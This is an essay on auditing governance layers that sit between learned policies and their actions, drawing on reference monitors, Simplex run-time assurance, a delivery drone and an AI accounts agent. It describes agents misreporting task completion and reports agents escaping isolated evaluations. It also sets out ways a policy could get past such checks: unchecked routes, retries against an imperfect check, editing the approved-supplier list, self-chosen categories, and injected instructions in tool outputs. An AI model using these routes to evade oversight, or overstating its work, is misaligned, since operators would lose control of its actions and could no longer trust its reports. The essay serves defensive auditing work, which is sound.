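# Auditing a governance layer separately from the learning system it constrains

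## The learning system, the governance layer and the reason to audit them separately

A learned policy is a component whose way of choosing actions comes from training, not from a programmer's instructions. It takes in a description of the current situation, such as camera images, sensor readings or the text of an email, and outputs a proposed action, such as a motor command or a call to a payment system. Its proposal depends on numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, which a training process adjusted until the outputs scored well on examples or in simulation. An engineer who can read every parameter may still be unable to predict what the component will do in a situation it has not encountered.

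Designers of some systems put a governance layer between the learned policy and its actions. The layer consists of explicit rules, a mechanism that applies them to each proposed action, a fallback for when the mechanism blocks one, and a decision log. The sequence is much the same in an aircraft and in office software. The policy proposes an action. The layer gathers the facts that the rules depend on, such as an altitude or an account number, applies the rules, and permits the action, replaces it or refers it to a person. It then logs the proposal, the facts, the version of the rules, the decision and what the system actually did. A policy in this position has bounded autonomy, which means that it can choose any action within stated limits and something outside it enforces those limits.

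An auditor can examine the governance layer without understanding the policy it constrains, just as a lift inspector can test the safety brake without knowing why the motor might overspeed.

### Two examples

A delivery drone flies with a learned controller that proposes a new velocity ten times a second. Its operator has promised that it will never rise more than 120 m above the ground. The governance layer reads the drone's rate of climb and its altitude, which has a stated error of at most 2 m. It passes the proposed velocity to the motors unless doing so would leave the drone unable to stay within that limit. In that case the fallback takes over, and the drone levels off and descends.

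The other example is a software agent built on a large language model. A company's accounts department uses it to read invoices, look up suppliers and pay them. The agent does each of these through a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out, and every tool call goes first to a rule engine. The engine permits a payment of up to €1,000 if the supplier is on an approved list and there is a matching invoice. It refers larger payments to a person and blocks any payment to an account that is not on the list.

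The rule engine can make two kinds of error even when it follows its rules exactly. If it pays €800 against a forged invoice that matches an order on file, it has made a false allow, which means it permitted an action it should have blocked or referred. If it holds back the monthly rent of €1,050, which the company has paid without trouble for years, it has made a false review, because a person must now check a payment the engine could safely have allowed.

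### Why testing the policy does not settle the matter

The obvious alternative is to leave out the layer and test the policy until everyone is satisfied. How far that gets depends on how rare the failures have to be, and a short calculation gives the answer. Suppose the policy fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Find the p at which that chance drops to 5%:

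(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the zero-failure bound, if n independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Any higher rate would produce no failures in n trials less than one time in twenty. Three thousand flights without a failure put the rate below about one in a thousand, which may well be enough for a modest target.

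Testing is a hopeless way to show that a system meets a demanding reliability target. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022). If each flight hour counts as one trial, the bound requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night some 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) reaches the same conclusion about life-critical software in general, and finds that reliability growth models do not remove the need for excessive testing. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) says more mildly that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively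 modest". Both papers concern software in general, including code that an engineer can read, so their conclusions do not depend on the software being learned.

The bound is even less useful for a learned policy, because it holds only for the policy that flew and only in conditions like those of the trials. Three thousand flights in calm weather provide little evidence about how the policy will handle gusts between tall buildings. Retraining produces a different policy, so a cautious auditor would reset n to zero.

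Mathematical proof would avoid the counting problem, and researchers have proved some properties of small neural controllers, but the outlook for large models is poor. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that formal verification runs into severe scaling problems when engineers apply it directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose models now used in vehicles and robots. It is also hard to specify what such a model should do. They add that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system stays within its operational constraints, because information can be lost or change meaning at each step from sensor to action. They propose building explicit boundaries around the model instead of trying to make the model itself the trusted core.

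### The reference monitor

That remedy dates from the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A malicious user with a legitimate account could write and run any program, and nobody could vet every program in advance. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed controlling what programs could access instead. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do, regardless of the program's purpose or its author's honesty. The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

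Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea:

- It must be tamper-proof, since whoever can alter the check has defeated it.
- The system must always invoke it. This is the property that later writers call complete mediation: every consequential action passes through the layer before it takes effect.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness the evaluators can assure, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases.

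Anderson reasoned that any programs allowed to skip the check belong to the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. For auditors of modern systems, this means that exempting a component from the check adds it to the audit.

GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed all of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But for input and output the program had to call on the supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. Even if the supervisor is counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to analyse completely, running to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study.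 Volume 2*, considered it virtually impossible to validate even the static design of operating systems of 100,000 instructions or more. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

In the study, Anderson was also sceptical of break-in attempts as evidence. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but if it fails, he wrote, the system's security is unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who was in the team. The same limitation applies when testers try to provoke a learned policy into misbehaving and fail.

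The reference monitor concept assumes that the system identifies each user correctly, that guards and locks protect the machines, and that the hardware works. A reference monitor that receives a false identity will enforce the wrong permissions even when the monitor itself is working correctly.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers arrived at a similar separation for a different reason. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described factories that kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. In one anecdote, a line manager refused to install a process improvement that a research department had made on a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the control program had brought the whole process down.

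Running several computers and taking a majority vote does not help here. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed allowing controllers to behave differently so long as they all meet the same requirements, and stating those requirements in terms of the plant (the machinery under control) and the data going in and out. Their model places no condition on a controller's internal state, which later made the design attractive for learned policies, although the 1995 report has nothing to do with machine learning.

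They called the design Simplex. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, worked through the control problems it raises and applied it to a vapour-deposition system of the kind that semiconductor manufacturers use. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a compact account of how it works. An advanced controller runs the plant for performance. Engineers certify a second, baseline controller in advance to keep the plant inside a safety region. A decision module, certified in the same way, monitors the plant's state and hands control to the baseline controller if the plant could leave the safety region within the next update period.

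In 2001 Lui Sha turned the design into a general principle in an article called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha illustrated the principle with a sorting example, which he repeated in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it of a fast one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then tests whether the output is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. Sha points out that the result is correct whatever replaces the fast program, even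 a person sorting by hand.

Physical control is harder to check than sorting, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's system instead checks whether the plant would still be within the margin from which the simple controller can keep it stable after the command. If not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the command without knowing whether it is correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of this design in use. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller was based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary one can handle.

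Engineers now use "run-time assurance" for the wider family of methods that monitor an untrusted function in operation and switch to a trusted one before the system crosses a safety limit. These methods appeal to auditors partly because they reduce the cost of verification. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety mechanism does not get harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and does not need to be verified again when the main controller changes. A company that retrains its policy every month would probably find it too expensive to repeat the verification each time.

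Simplex also supplies a fallback action, which the reference monitor lacks. When a computer blocks access to a file, it usually doesn't need to do anything else, but a drone in the air still needs a safe command to follow after one is rejected.

### The argument that the audit tests

Put the two traditions together and they yield an argument with four premises:

1. Every consequential action passes through a layer that the policy cannot alter.
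2. The facts that the layer receives are true within a stated error.
3. The rules, as the running software applies them, exclude the hazards, with allowance for that error.
4. The fallback leaves the system safe.

If all four conditions hold, the bound holds whatever the policy proposes and however it arrived at the proposal. Suppose the system starts in a safe state. Any proposal has to go through the layer, because there is no other route to the motors or the bank. If the layer permits the proposal, the rules have excluded the hazard using facts that are accurate enough for the purpose. If the layer blocks it, the fallback runs and leaves the system safe. Either way, the system is in a safe state when the next proposal arrives, so the same reasoning applies again.

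The logic is hard to fault, so the conclusion depends on the premises, and each of them can fail while the layer appears to work perfectly. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes such a layer for software agents and is open about its limits. The agent has no power to carry out a high-risk action. It has to collect signed statements from independent sources, for instance that a software build passed its tests, and a fixed policy uses them to decide whether the action goes ahead. But the scheme covers only the actions that somebody has designated as high-risk. For the accounts agent, editing the list of approved suppliers might look like clerical work, yet an agent that can add an account to that list can get around the payment rule without touching the rule engine.

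The governance layer can also fail because the facts it relies on are wrong. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, as Salfeld-Nebgen concedes, and a fact can change between the check and the action. The drone has the same problem if its altimeter drifts by more than the stated 2 m.

Rules can be wrong even when the layer enforces them faithfully. The €1,000 limit applies to each payment and not to the total, so twenty payments of €900 to one supplier may all pass if there are matching invoices. In physical systems, a rule can fail to account for momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall but certainly will. A drone climbing fast at 119 m is in a similar position, so its layer has to check the rate of climb as well as the height.

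Finally, the fallback depends on the accuracy of the model used to design it. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model engineers used to derive them. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds, so Simplex's original safe controller may not work on the damaged machine. A drone that has lost a rotor, for example, may be unable to perform the gentle descent that its designers tested on an intact one.

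The premises must also hold "whatever the policy proposes", which is a stronger requirement than it may seem. A policy that training has rewarded for quick deliveries might come to fly just under the ceiling all day, where an altitude error matters most. A good record under last year's more cautious policy would then be weak evidence that the premises still hold. The safest assumption for the auditor is still the one from 1972, that the program being checked is hostile, even if nobody believes that of this particular policy.

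To check the premises against a real system, the auditor needs traceability, which means documented links between hazard, requirement, rule, test, decision and outcome that can be followed in both directions. For example, the auditor should be able to trace the hazard of a collision with a light aircraft to the 120 m rule, the tests of that rule and last Tuesday's blocked climb, and back again. An assurance case, the structured argument that reviewers eventually read, depends on these links.

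Even a complete success would leave much about the policy unknown. A drone that hovers at 60 m until its battery runs low and then lands with the parcel still on board has kept its bound. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller, and a drone whose layer has to step in every few seconds probably delivers very little. A drone could also keep its bound while behaving badly, for example by filming through bedroom windows at 30 m. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can break a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps, and he compares this to a physician writing a procedurally valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose. The layer will approve every step if its rules do not cover the purpose.

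## Checking that the layer is separate and that every action passes through it

The audit starts by checking the first premise, that every consequential action passes through a layer the policy cannot alter. The auditor lists every route by which the policy can affect the outside world and shows that each one crosses the layer. The auditor also lists everything the policy can write to and confirms that the configuration in use is the one being audited.

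### Listing the routes

The drone's main route runs from the policy's proposed velocity, through the layer, to the motors, but there may be others. A cable from the policy's computer to a maintenance port that accepts motor commands would be another route, and so is any message that can change the drone's maximum rate of climb. The accounts agent has its payment tool, but it may also have a browser with a saved login to the bank, or access to a password in a configuration file. Credentials belong on the list because an agent with the bank password can make payments without the payment tool.

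*ZeroGate* (2026), a design for checking the actions of software agents, lists several routes that are easy to forget: retries, alternate credentials, direct calls through a service's software kit, shell commands, and background programs that run queued jobs. An auditor will find these by reading network rules, account permissions and wiring diagrams. The agent's documentation is a poor guide because it describes the intended routes.

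Even a careful developer can miscount the paths that go through a gateway. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system with a checking gateway in its kernel, the privileged core that controls access to files and networks. The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system went through the gateway. Son withdrew the claim after a recount found only 59 paths, 43 of which went through the gateway. Ten of the other sixteen only read descriptive data or touch nothing that needs protection, but six, including commands to store data and send messages, reach real resources without a check. A coverage percentage would summarize this result poorly, because a hostile agent needs only one unchecked path.

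It helps to list routes by their effect. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a system closed for an action only if every path to an equivalent effect either goes through authorisation or is unavailable to the agent. For the accounts agent, the effect is money leaving the company's account. The agent might do this with the payment tool, the bank's website or a change to a standing order, so a system whose rule engine guards only the payment tool is not closed for payments. *Metis* (2026), which describes a similar layer, concludes that a gate must report which paths to an effect it covers.

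Li and colleagues claim to prevent a forbidden action only where the system is closed for that action. On other isolated channels, their software checks the result afterwards, which may be good enough for a draft report but is too late for a bank transfer.

### Showing that each route crosses the layer

An architecture diagram with an arrow through a box marked "policy check" is weak evidence, because the check's effectiveness depends largely on where it runs. The weakest position is inside the agent's own process. Son points out that a safety library there has the same privileges as the agent, so the agent's process can undo whatever the library does.

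A common improvement is a wrapper, code that a developer puts around each tool so that calls go to the layer first. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of how well agent software enforces its own controls, notes that this protects only the tools the developer remembers to wrap. If the operating system's kernel instead forces all network traffic through the layer, it will refuse a network request from an unwrapped tool. Files, shared memory and messages between programs still need a similar kernel policy, or developers must remember to wrap every tool that uses them.

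*AgentBouncer* (2026) places the check lower still. It intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the kernel, and evaluates each one before the kernel carries it out. If a tool attempts something harmful partway through a job that looks harmless, this check can block the harmful step and let the rest finish. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the more general condition that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act that bypasses the check. Isolation is needed to meet that condition.

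*ZeroGate* suggests that the auditor use the agent's actual credentials to try to reach the destination without going through the gate, then stop the gate and check that no other program can carry out the protected operation. For the accounts agent, the auditor could switch off the rule engine and try to send one cent to a test account from the agent's machine. If the cent arrives, some route bypasses the rule engine. For the drone, the auditor could run a bench test with the propellers off, shutting down the layer, sending a velocity command from the policy's computer and watching whether the motors respond. These tests are better run by someone who did not build the system.

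The tests are worth running even where isolation seems certain. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents in supposedly isolated evaluations had reached outside systems.

A layer can also sit on every route without stopping anything. Companies often run a new layer in shadow mode at first, recording what it would have decided while every action goes ahead. *ZeroGate* warns that shadow mode can reveal missing connections but cannot show that the layer prevents anything, and that operators should not count observe-only connections as enforcement. An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, separates the policy decision point, where software decides whether an action should proceed, from the policy enforcement point, where the decision takes effect. Its author believes that many companies have only the first, so they can score an action's risk but the action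 goes ahead regardless. The article is one practitioner's opinion and offers no survey to support it, but the distinction is easy to check. Because a layer that blocks nothing could still log "block" decisions, the auditor should pick some payments logged as blocked and confirm with the bank that the money never left.

A layer can mediate every action and still make bad decisions. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) present a governance layer for robots and claim to prove that it mediates every action at the boundary. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. If the proof is right, the other 3.8% were false allows, meaning that they passed through the layer and it permitted them. The auditor then has to look for the cause in the rules or the facts, since closing more routes around the layer would not help.

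### What the policy can write to

To check that the mechanism is tamper-proof, as Anderson requires, the auditor makes another list. It should include the rules, the thresholds, any tables the rules use, the layer's program files, stored credentials, the agent's memory and the decision log. The auditor then determines whether the policy can change each item, directly or through some tool.

Indirect ways for the learning system to affect the layer are harder to spot. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes a layer called AgentWarden that writes its list of forbidden tools into a configuration file, which the agent's software reloads while it is running. This lets operators change permissions without a restart, but an auditor would want to know whether the agent's file-writing tool can write to that file. On a drone, the policy and the layer may share a processor, in which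 case a slow policy could delay the layer's check without changing its code.

Many software agents keep notes between sessions, so text saved from a malicious email today could influence a payment next week. This should not matter much if the layer already treats the policy as hostile, since corrupted notes change only what the policy proposes. It matters a great deal if the layer also reads the notes, for instance to check whether somebody has already approved a supplier. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) addresses this by recording where stored data came from. Five of its ten checkpoints track the origin of data, and the other five use that origin to decide whether an action may go ahead. Data without a recorded origin counts as untrusted, so anything the tracking missed cannot authorise an action.

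The log is a special case because the policy has to trigger new entries in it, but the policy should have no way to change or delete them.

### Confirming that the deployed layer is the audited one

An audit of one configuration is of little use if the company runs another. For software, the auditor can compute a cryptographic hash of the rules, settings and program files and compare it with the hash of the files in service. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the files changes. But the hashes can match even when the layer is switched off, and a layer may be on in one operating mode and off in another.

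On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records that these systems were active when a person drove the car but switched off automatically when Uber's computer drove it. An inspector who tested them with a person driving would have found them working.

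Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. The design also did not allow emergency braking to make such a crash less severe. The system relied on the human operator to intervene, and she had been looking down towards her phone.

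Volvo later simulated how its own systems would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, at the top of the range in which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

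The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had increased the risk of testing on public roads by deactivating Volvo's systems without fully replacing their functions, which removed a layer of redundancy. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during computer control. An auditor should therefore check the configuration in every operating mode, and most carefully in the mode where the learned policy is in control.

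### The substitution test

In a substitution test, the auditor replaces the trained policy in simulation with a random or deliberately bad one and checks whether the system still stays within its limits. If the bound does not depend on the policy, it should hold for the replacement too.

Run-time assurance suits this test because its designers treat the primary controller as interchangeable. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024), that controller may be a trained neural network, a classical controller or a human operator. If a layer will not run with a substitute, perhaps because it needs a confidence score from the original network, the auditor has found a dependency before the simulation starts.

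Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when the bound should survive. In their model the layer decides, before each action, on a set of actions it would permit. The policy's proposal goes ahead if it is in the set, and otherwise a certified fallback takes over. The policy must have no other channel to the machinery. Let α_t be an upper limit on the chance that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, and let η be the risk left over in the design, such as the chance that the fallback fails. Then over T steps

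P(violation) ≤ α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T + η.

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the policy, so the bound holds even if somebody replaces the policy halfway through with an adversary that can see the true state and the permitted set. But the bound grows with the number of decisions. A drone that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so a risk of one in a billion per decision adds up to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, not counting η.

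Wan and colleagues also found a weakness in a common kind of layer that tests each proposal separately. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and the policy may try again after a rejection. If all its proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. This can happen even if the policy isn't malicious, because many planners routinely retry. The better solution is to control the chance that the whole permitted set contains any unsafe action. A cruder one is to limit the number of retries and switch the system to its fallback when they run out.

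The choice of substitute therefore matters, and a purely random one can be a weak test. Suppose the drone starts at 60 m and a random policy picks a vertical velocity between −5 and +5 m/s ten times a second. Each step moves the drone up or down by at most half a metre, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 m. After ten minutes, or 6,000 steps, the standard deviation of its height is 0.29 × √6,000 ≈ 22 m. The drone would reach the 120 m ceiling in fewer than one flight in a hundred, and the other flights would hardly test the rule. The auditor will learn more from a policy that always climbs at full speed, one that flies just below the ceiling, and one that repeats every rejected proposal with a slight change. For the accounts agent, a short script that reads the payment rules and tries everything close to their limits is enough.

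The auditor should also run the bad policy with the layer switched off. If the drone stays under 120 m anyway, the original pass showed nothing about the layer.

A pass shows that the layer enforced the bound on those substitutes in that simulator, without relying on anything the trained policy had learned. Proving that it would do so for every policy takes a proof like that of Wan and colleagues or an exhaustive search. A pass also doesn't cover anything missing from the simulator, which probably includes the maintenance port, and the simulated altimeter may be more reliable than the real one.

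A failure is often more informative than a pass. If a layer checks the drone's height once a second and the trained policy always climbs slowly near the ceiling, the pair could fly for years without a violation. A substitute policy that climbs at 5 m/s would pass the ceiling between checks within minutes, and the trained policy might do the same after its next round of retraining.

### Layers that learn

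Some governance layers have learned parts, which brings back the difficulty that the separate audit was meant to avoid. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue for such parts in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, because an agent's behaviour can drift after a model update or under pressure from an attacker while its permissions stay the same, and a rule that checks one action at a time cannot detect the change. A fixed limit on the total would catch their example of five consecutive $4,800 transfers to one destination, as it would the twenty €900 payments, and would still be easy to audit. Drift is the better argument for adaptive checks, since nobody can write a rule in advance for an unforeseen pattern.

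Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, uses a learning rule to choose the threshold that best balances false alarms against missed anomalies. The threshold may therefore change after the auditor approves it, so tests run in March are weak evidence about June. The auditor has to examine the learning rule instead, including its rewards and penalties. Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather have false alarms than missed dangers, yet they penalise a false positive by 2 points and a false negative by only 1. If the terms have their usual meanings, those penalties favour missed dangers over false alarms.

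They also propose a restriction that makes an adaptive system easier to audit. The component that adjusts limits during operation can tighten a limit or stop the agent, but it can never loosen a limit. The auditor can then examine the loosest setting, and if the bound holds there, it should hold at every tighter setting, provided that the fallback is safe however often it runs. The drawback is that false reviews increase as limits tighten, and eventually somebody will want to reset the limits, which amounts to a rule change. Marín and Chaudhary prove that their system always has a permissible move, but the proof depends on always counting stopping as permissible, and a drone in mid-air cannot simply stop. They leave the quantitative evaluation to later work.

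AgentWarden goes further and learns the permissions themselves. A reinforcement-learning policy (one trained by trial and reward) learns from the audit log which of 17 tools to reveal to an agent for each type of task. Its training rewards completed tasks and penalises unused tools and blocked calls. Since the agent's own calls fill that log, the agent has some influence over its future permissions, even if it cannot edit the entries. Sidik and Rokach apply fixed limits after the learned prediction, so AgentWarden never offers the agent the tools for starting other agents and allows shell commands only at a high trust level. An auditor can verify those limits without understanding the learned policy.

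In Sidik and Rokach's test of AgentWarden on 500 tasks, fixed rules blocked all 70 attempts to run shell commands and all 8 attempts to start another agent. But on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material such as emails and files, the whole system reduced the attackers' success rate only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive through the outputs of tools, while AgentWarden governs calls to tools. Their explanation is only partly reassuring, because an attack usually succeeds when the agent goes on to make a call, and the layer permitted those calls.

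A language model can also act as a judge inside the layer, where it may recognise dangers that no rule mentions. Son's gateway, which combines fixed rules with a language model, caught 30 of 37 dangerous tool calls in a test set that Son had labelled himself. Without the model, it caught only 10. This is a strong argument for including one, although the full gateway also blocked 9 of 64 harmless calls.

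*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) compared a single judge with a panel of different models on proposed changes to cloud computing systems. The single judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%. Those figures exclude ambiguous cases, where good judgement would presumably matter most. The panel took a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk, which is too slow for a drone that needs ten decisions a second.

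A panel's advantage depends on its members making different mistakes. If three judges each erred 18.5% of the time and did so independently, all three would approve the same unsafe change about 0.6% of the time (0.185³). Three copies of one model could all make the same mistakes, and would then approve it 18.5% of the time. He and Yu therefore assume a high correlation between judges from the same model family unless they have better evidence.

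An auditor should find out whether the language model acting as judge can only refuse actions or can also approve them. In Son's gateway any refusal is final, so the model can only narrow what the fixed rules permit. AgentBouncer settles common requests with a fixed profile and passes the rest to a language model, which can approve them on its own. The auditor therefore has no fixed bound to verify for the requests the model decides. The best available evidence is an error rate, measured for one version of the model with one set of instructions on one collection of cases.

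Adaptive checks can be useful, particularly against attackers who also adapt. The system is easiest to audit when these checks operate within fixed outer limits that no learned component can loosen. The auditor can then vouch for the outer limits and separately report how much the learned checks were measured to reduce risk, noting that the reduction may not last.

### Shared inputs

The policy and the layer can be separate pieces of software and still fail together. Suppose the drone's policy makes unsafe proposals at a rate of 10⁻² per hour, or one every hundred hours, and the layer misses one unsafe proposal in a thousand. If the two errors are independent, the drone breaks its limit at a rate of

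10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Now suppose that both take their height from the same altimeter, which develops a fault at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and then reads too low. The policy climbs too high, and the layer, working from the same false reading, lets it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two safeguards at once. The total rate becomes

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

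which is eleven times higher. Making the layer ten times better at catching unsafe proposals would hardly help, since the total would still be 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. A second, independent height sensor that exposed 99% of altimeter faults would bring it down to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

A substitution test will miss this problem if the simulated altimeter always gives correct readings. The auditor should inject sensor faults as well as bad policies.

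Labeling each input as assured or unassured also helps. An input is assured if engineers have demonstrated its error limits, such as the height from an altimeter with a verified error of at most 2 m. A neural network's estimate of height from camera images is usually unassured. The layer can still use such an estimate if an error in it can only make the layer more cautious. For example, the camera estimate may trigger a descent, but it may not permit a climb that the altimeter reading rules out. In ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for run-time assurance, a component called the input manager checks incoming data.

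Better rules cannot make up for missing information. Suppose the drone's true height is either 118 m or 120 m, and the altimeter gives the same reading in both cases. A climb of one metre is safe at 118 m but breaks the limit at 120 m. The layer cannot tell the two situations apart, so it has to permit the climb equally often in both. If it may permit the climb at 120 m at most 1% of the time, it can permit the harmless climb at 118 m at most 1% of the time too. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probability of any event in the data differs by at most δ between the two situations, the layer can permit the harmless climb at most 1% + δ of the time. A company that wants fewer false reviews without more false allows may have to buy a better sensor.

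Giving the monitor its own sensor can create new problems. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that they considered their two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret signals, and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it a command. An independent monitor needs a sensor that works while the policy's sensor is running, and a brake that gives the monitor's command priority when the two conflict.

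With software agents, the shared input is often text that the agent wrote. If the accounts agent fills in the category for each payment and the rules for utility bills are looser, the agent can choose the looser rules by writing "utility bill". Wan and colleagues' no-bypass condition excludes this, because the permitted set may not depend on anything new that the policy supplies. The rule engine should instead look up the category from the payee's account number. A language model that judges the agent's written reasons has the same weakness, and He and Yu list instructions hidden in that text among the attacks on their panel.

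An agent's account of its own work is unreliable even when nobody is attacking the agent. Li and colleagues ran seven language models on 87 tasks and found that the agents reported finishing more often than their work passed the official checks, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. A rule that releases payment when the agent reports that the goods have arrived would rely on the same kind of report.

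Independently attested facts, like the signed statements in Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, are a better basis for the check. The agent does not hold the signing keys, so it can deliver a statement but cannot alter it. Each signature also covers a unique request identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot attach the statement to another request or use it after it expires. For an €800 invoice, the purchasing system might sign a statement that the order exists, and the warehouse might sign one that the goods arrived. A short expiry time shortens the period between check and payment in which the facts could change, but does not eliminate it.

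The auditor still has to trace each statement back to its origin. If the purchasing system and the warehouse both copy their answers from one order database, a single false entry will produce two valid signatures. If the agent can edit that database, it can supply the false entry itself.

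## Auditing the written rules

Once the auditor knows that every payment goes through the rule engine, they read the rules. An auditor who knows nothing about accounting can still find many faults in them, such as payments that no rule covers or two rules that conflict. But the company has to decide whether €1,000 is the right limit.

### Five rules for the accounts agent

Suppose the company has written down its three payment rules. Someone then added a fourth because the engine kept holding back the rent, and a fifth is left over from when the limit was lower.

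1. Permit a payment of up to €1,000 to an account on the approved list if there is a matching invoice.
2. Refer a payment of more than €1,000 to an account on the approved list.
3. Block any payment to an account that is not on the list.
4. Permit any payment due under a standing contract, such as rent, to an account on the approved list.
5. Permit a payment of up to €200 to an account on the approved list if there is a matching invoice.

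Each rule looks sensible by itself. To see how they work together, the auditor lists the facts they depend on and tries every combination. Leaving aside rule 5's lower limit, there are four yes-or-no facts and so sixteen combinations, which fit into seven rows:

| On the list? | Amount | Invoice? | Contract? | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Either | Either | 3 | Block |
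| Yes | Up to €1,000 | Yes | No | 1 (and 5 up to €200) | Permit |
| Yes | Up to €1,000 | Yes | Yes | 1 and 4 (and 5 up to €200) | Permit |
| Yes | Up to €1,000 | No | Yes | 4 | Permit |
| Yes | Up to €1,000 | No | No | None | Gap |
| Yes | Over €1,000 | Either | No | 2 | Refer |
| Yes | Over €1,000 | Either | Yes | 2 and 4 | Conflict |

The rules don't cover a payment of, say, €400 made without an invoice to an approved supplier, so the outcome depends on the engine's default. If the default is to permit, the agent can send any approved supplier up to €1,000 at a time without an invoice.

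The table cannot show another kind of gap. All five rules are about payments, so none covers a request to add an account to the approved list. The auditor therefore also has to go through the agent's tools and check which rule covers each one. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026), a working draft about agents that repair network equipment, deals with this by fixing the list of possible actions in advance. The system discards any proposed action that is not in the developers' registry. The operator must also have put the action on an allow list, and a block list overrides both.

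The conflict is over the rent of €1,050, which rule 2 refers for approval and rule 4 permits. If the engine applies the first rule that matches, the result depends on the order of the rules in the file, and an employee who sorts the file alphabetically could change which payments need approval. The auditor can test for this by shuffling the rules, running the same requests again and checking whether any decisions change.

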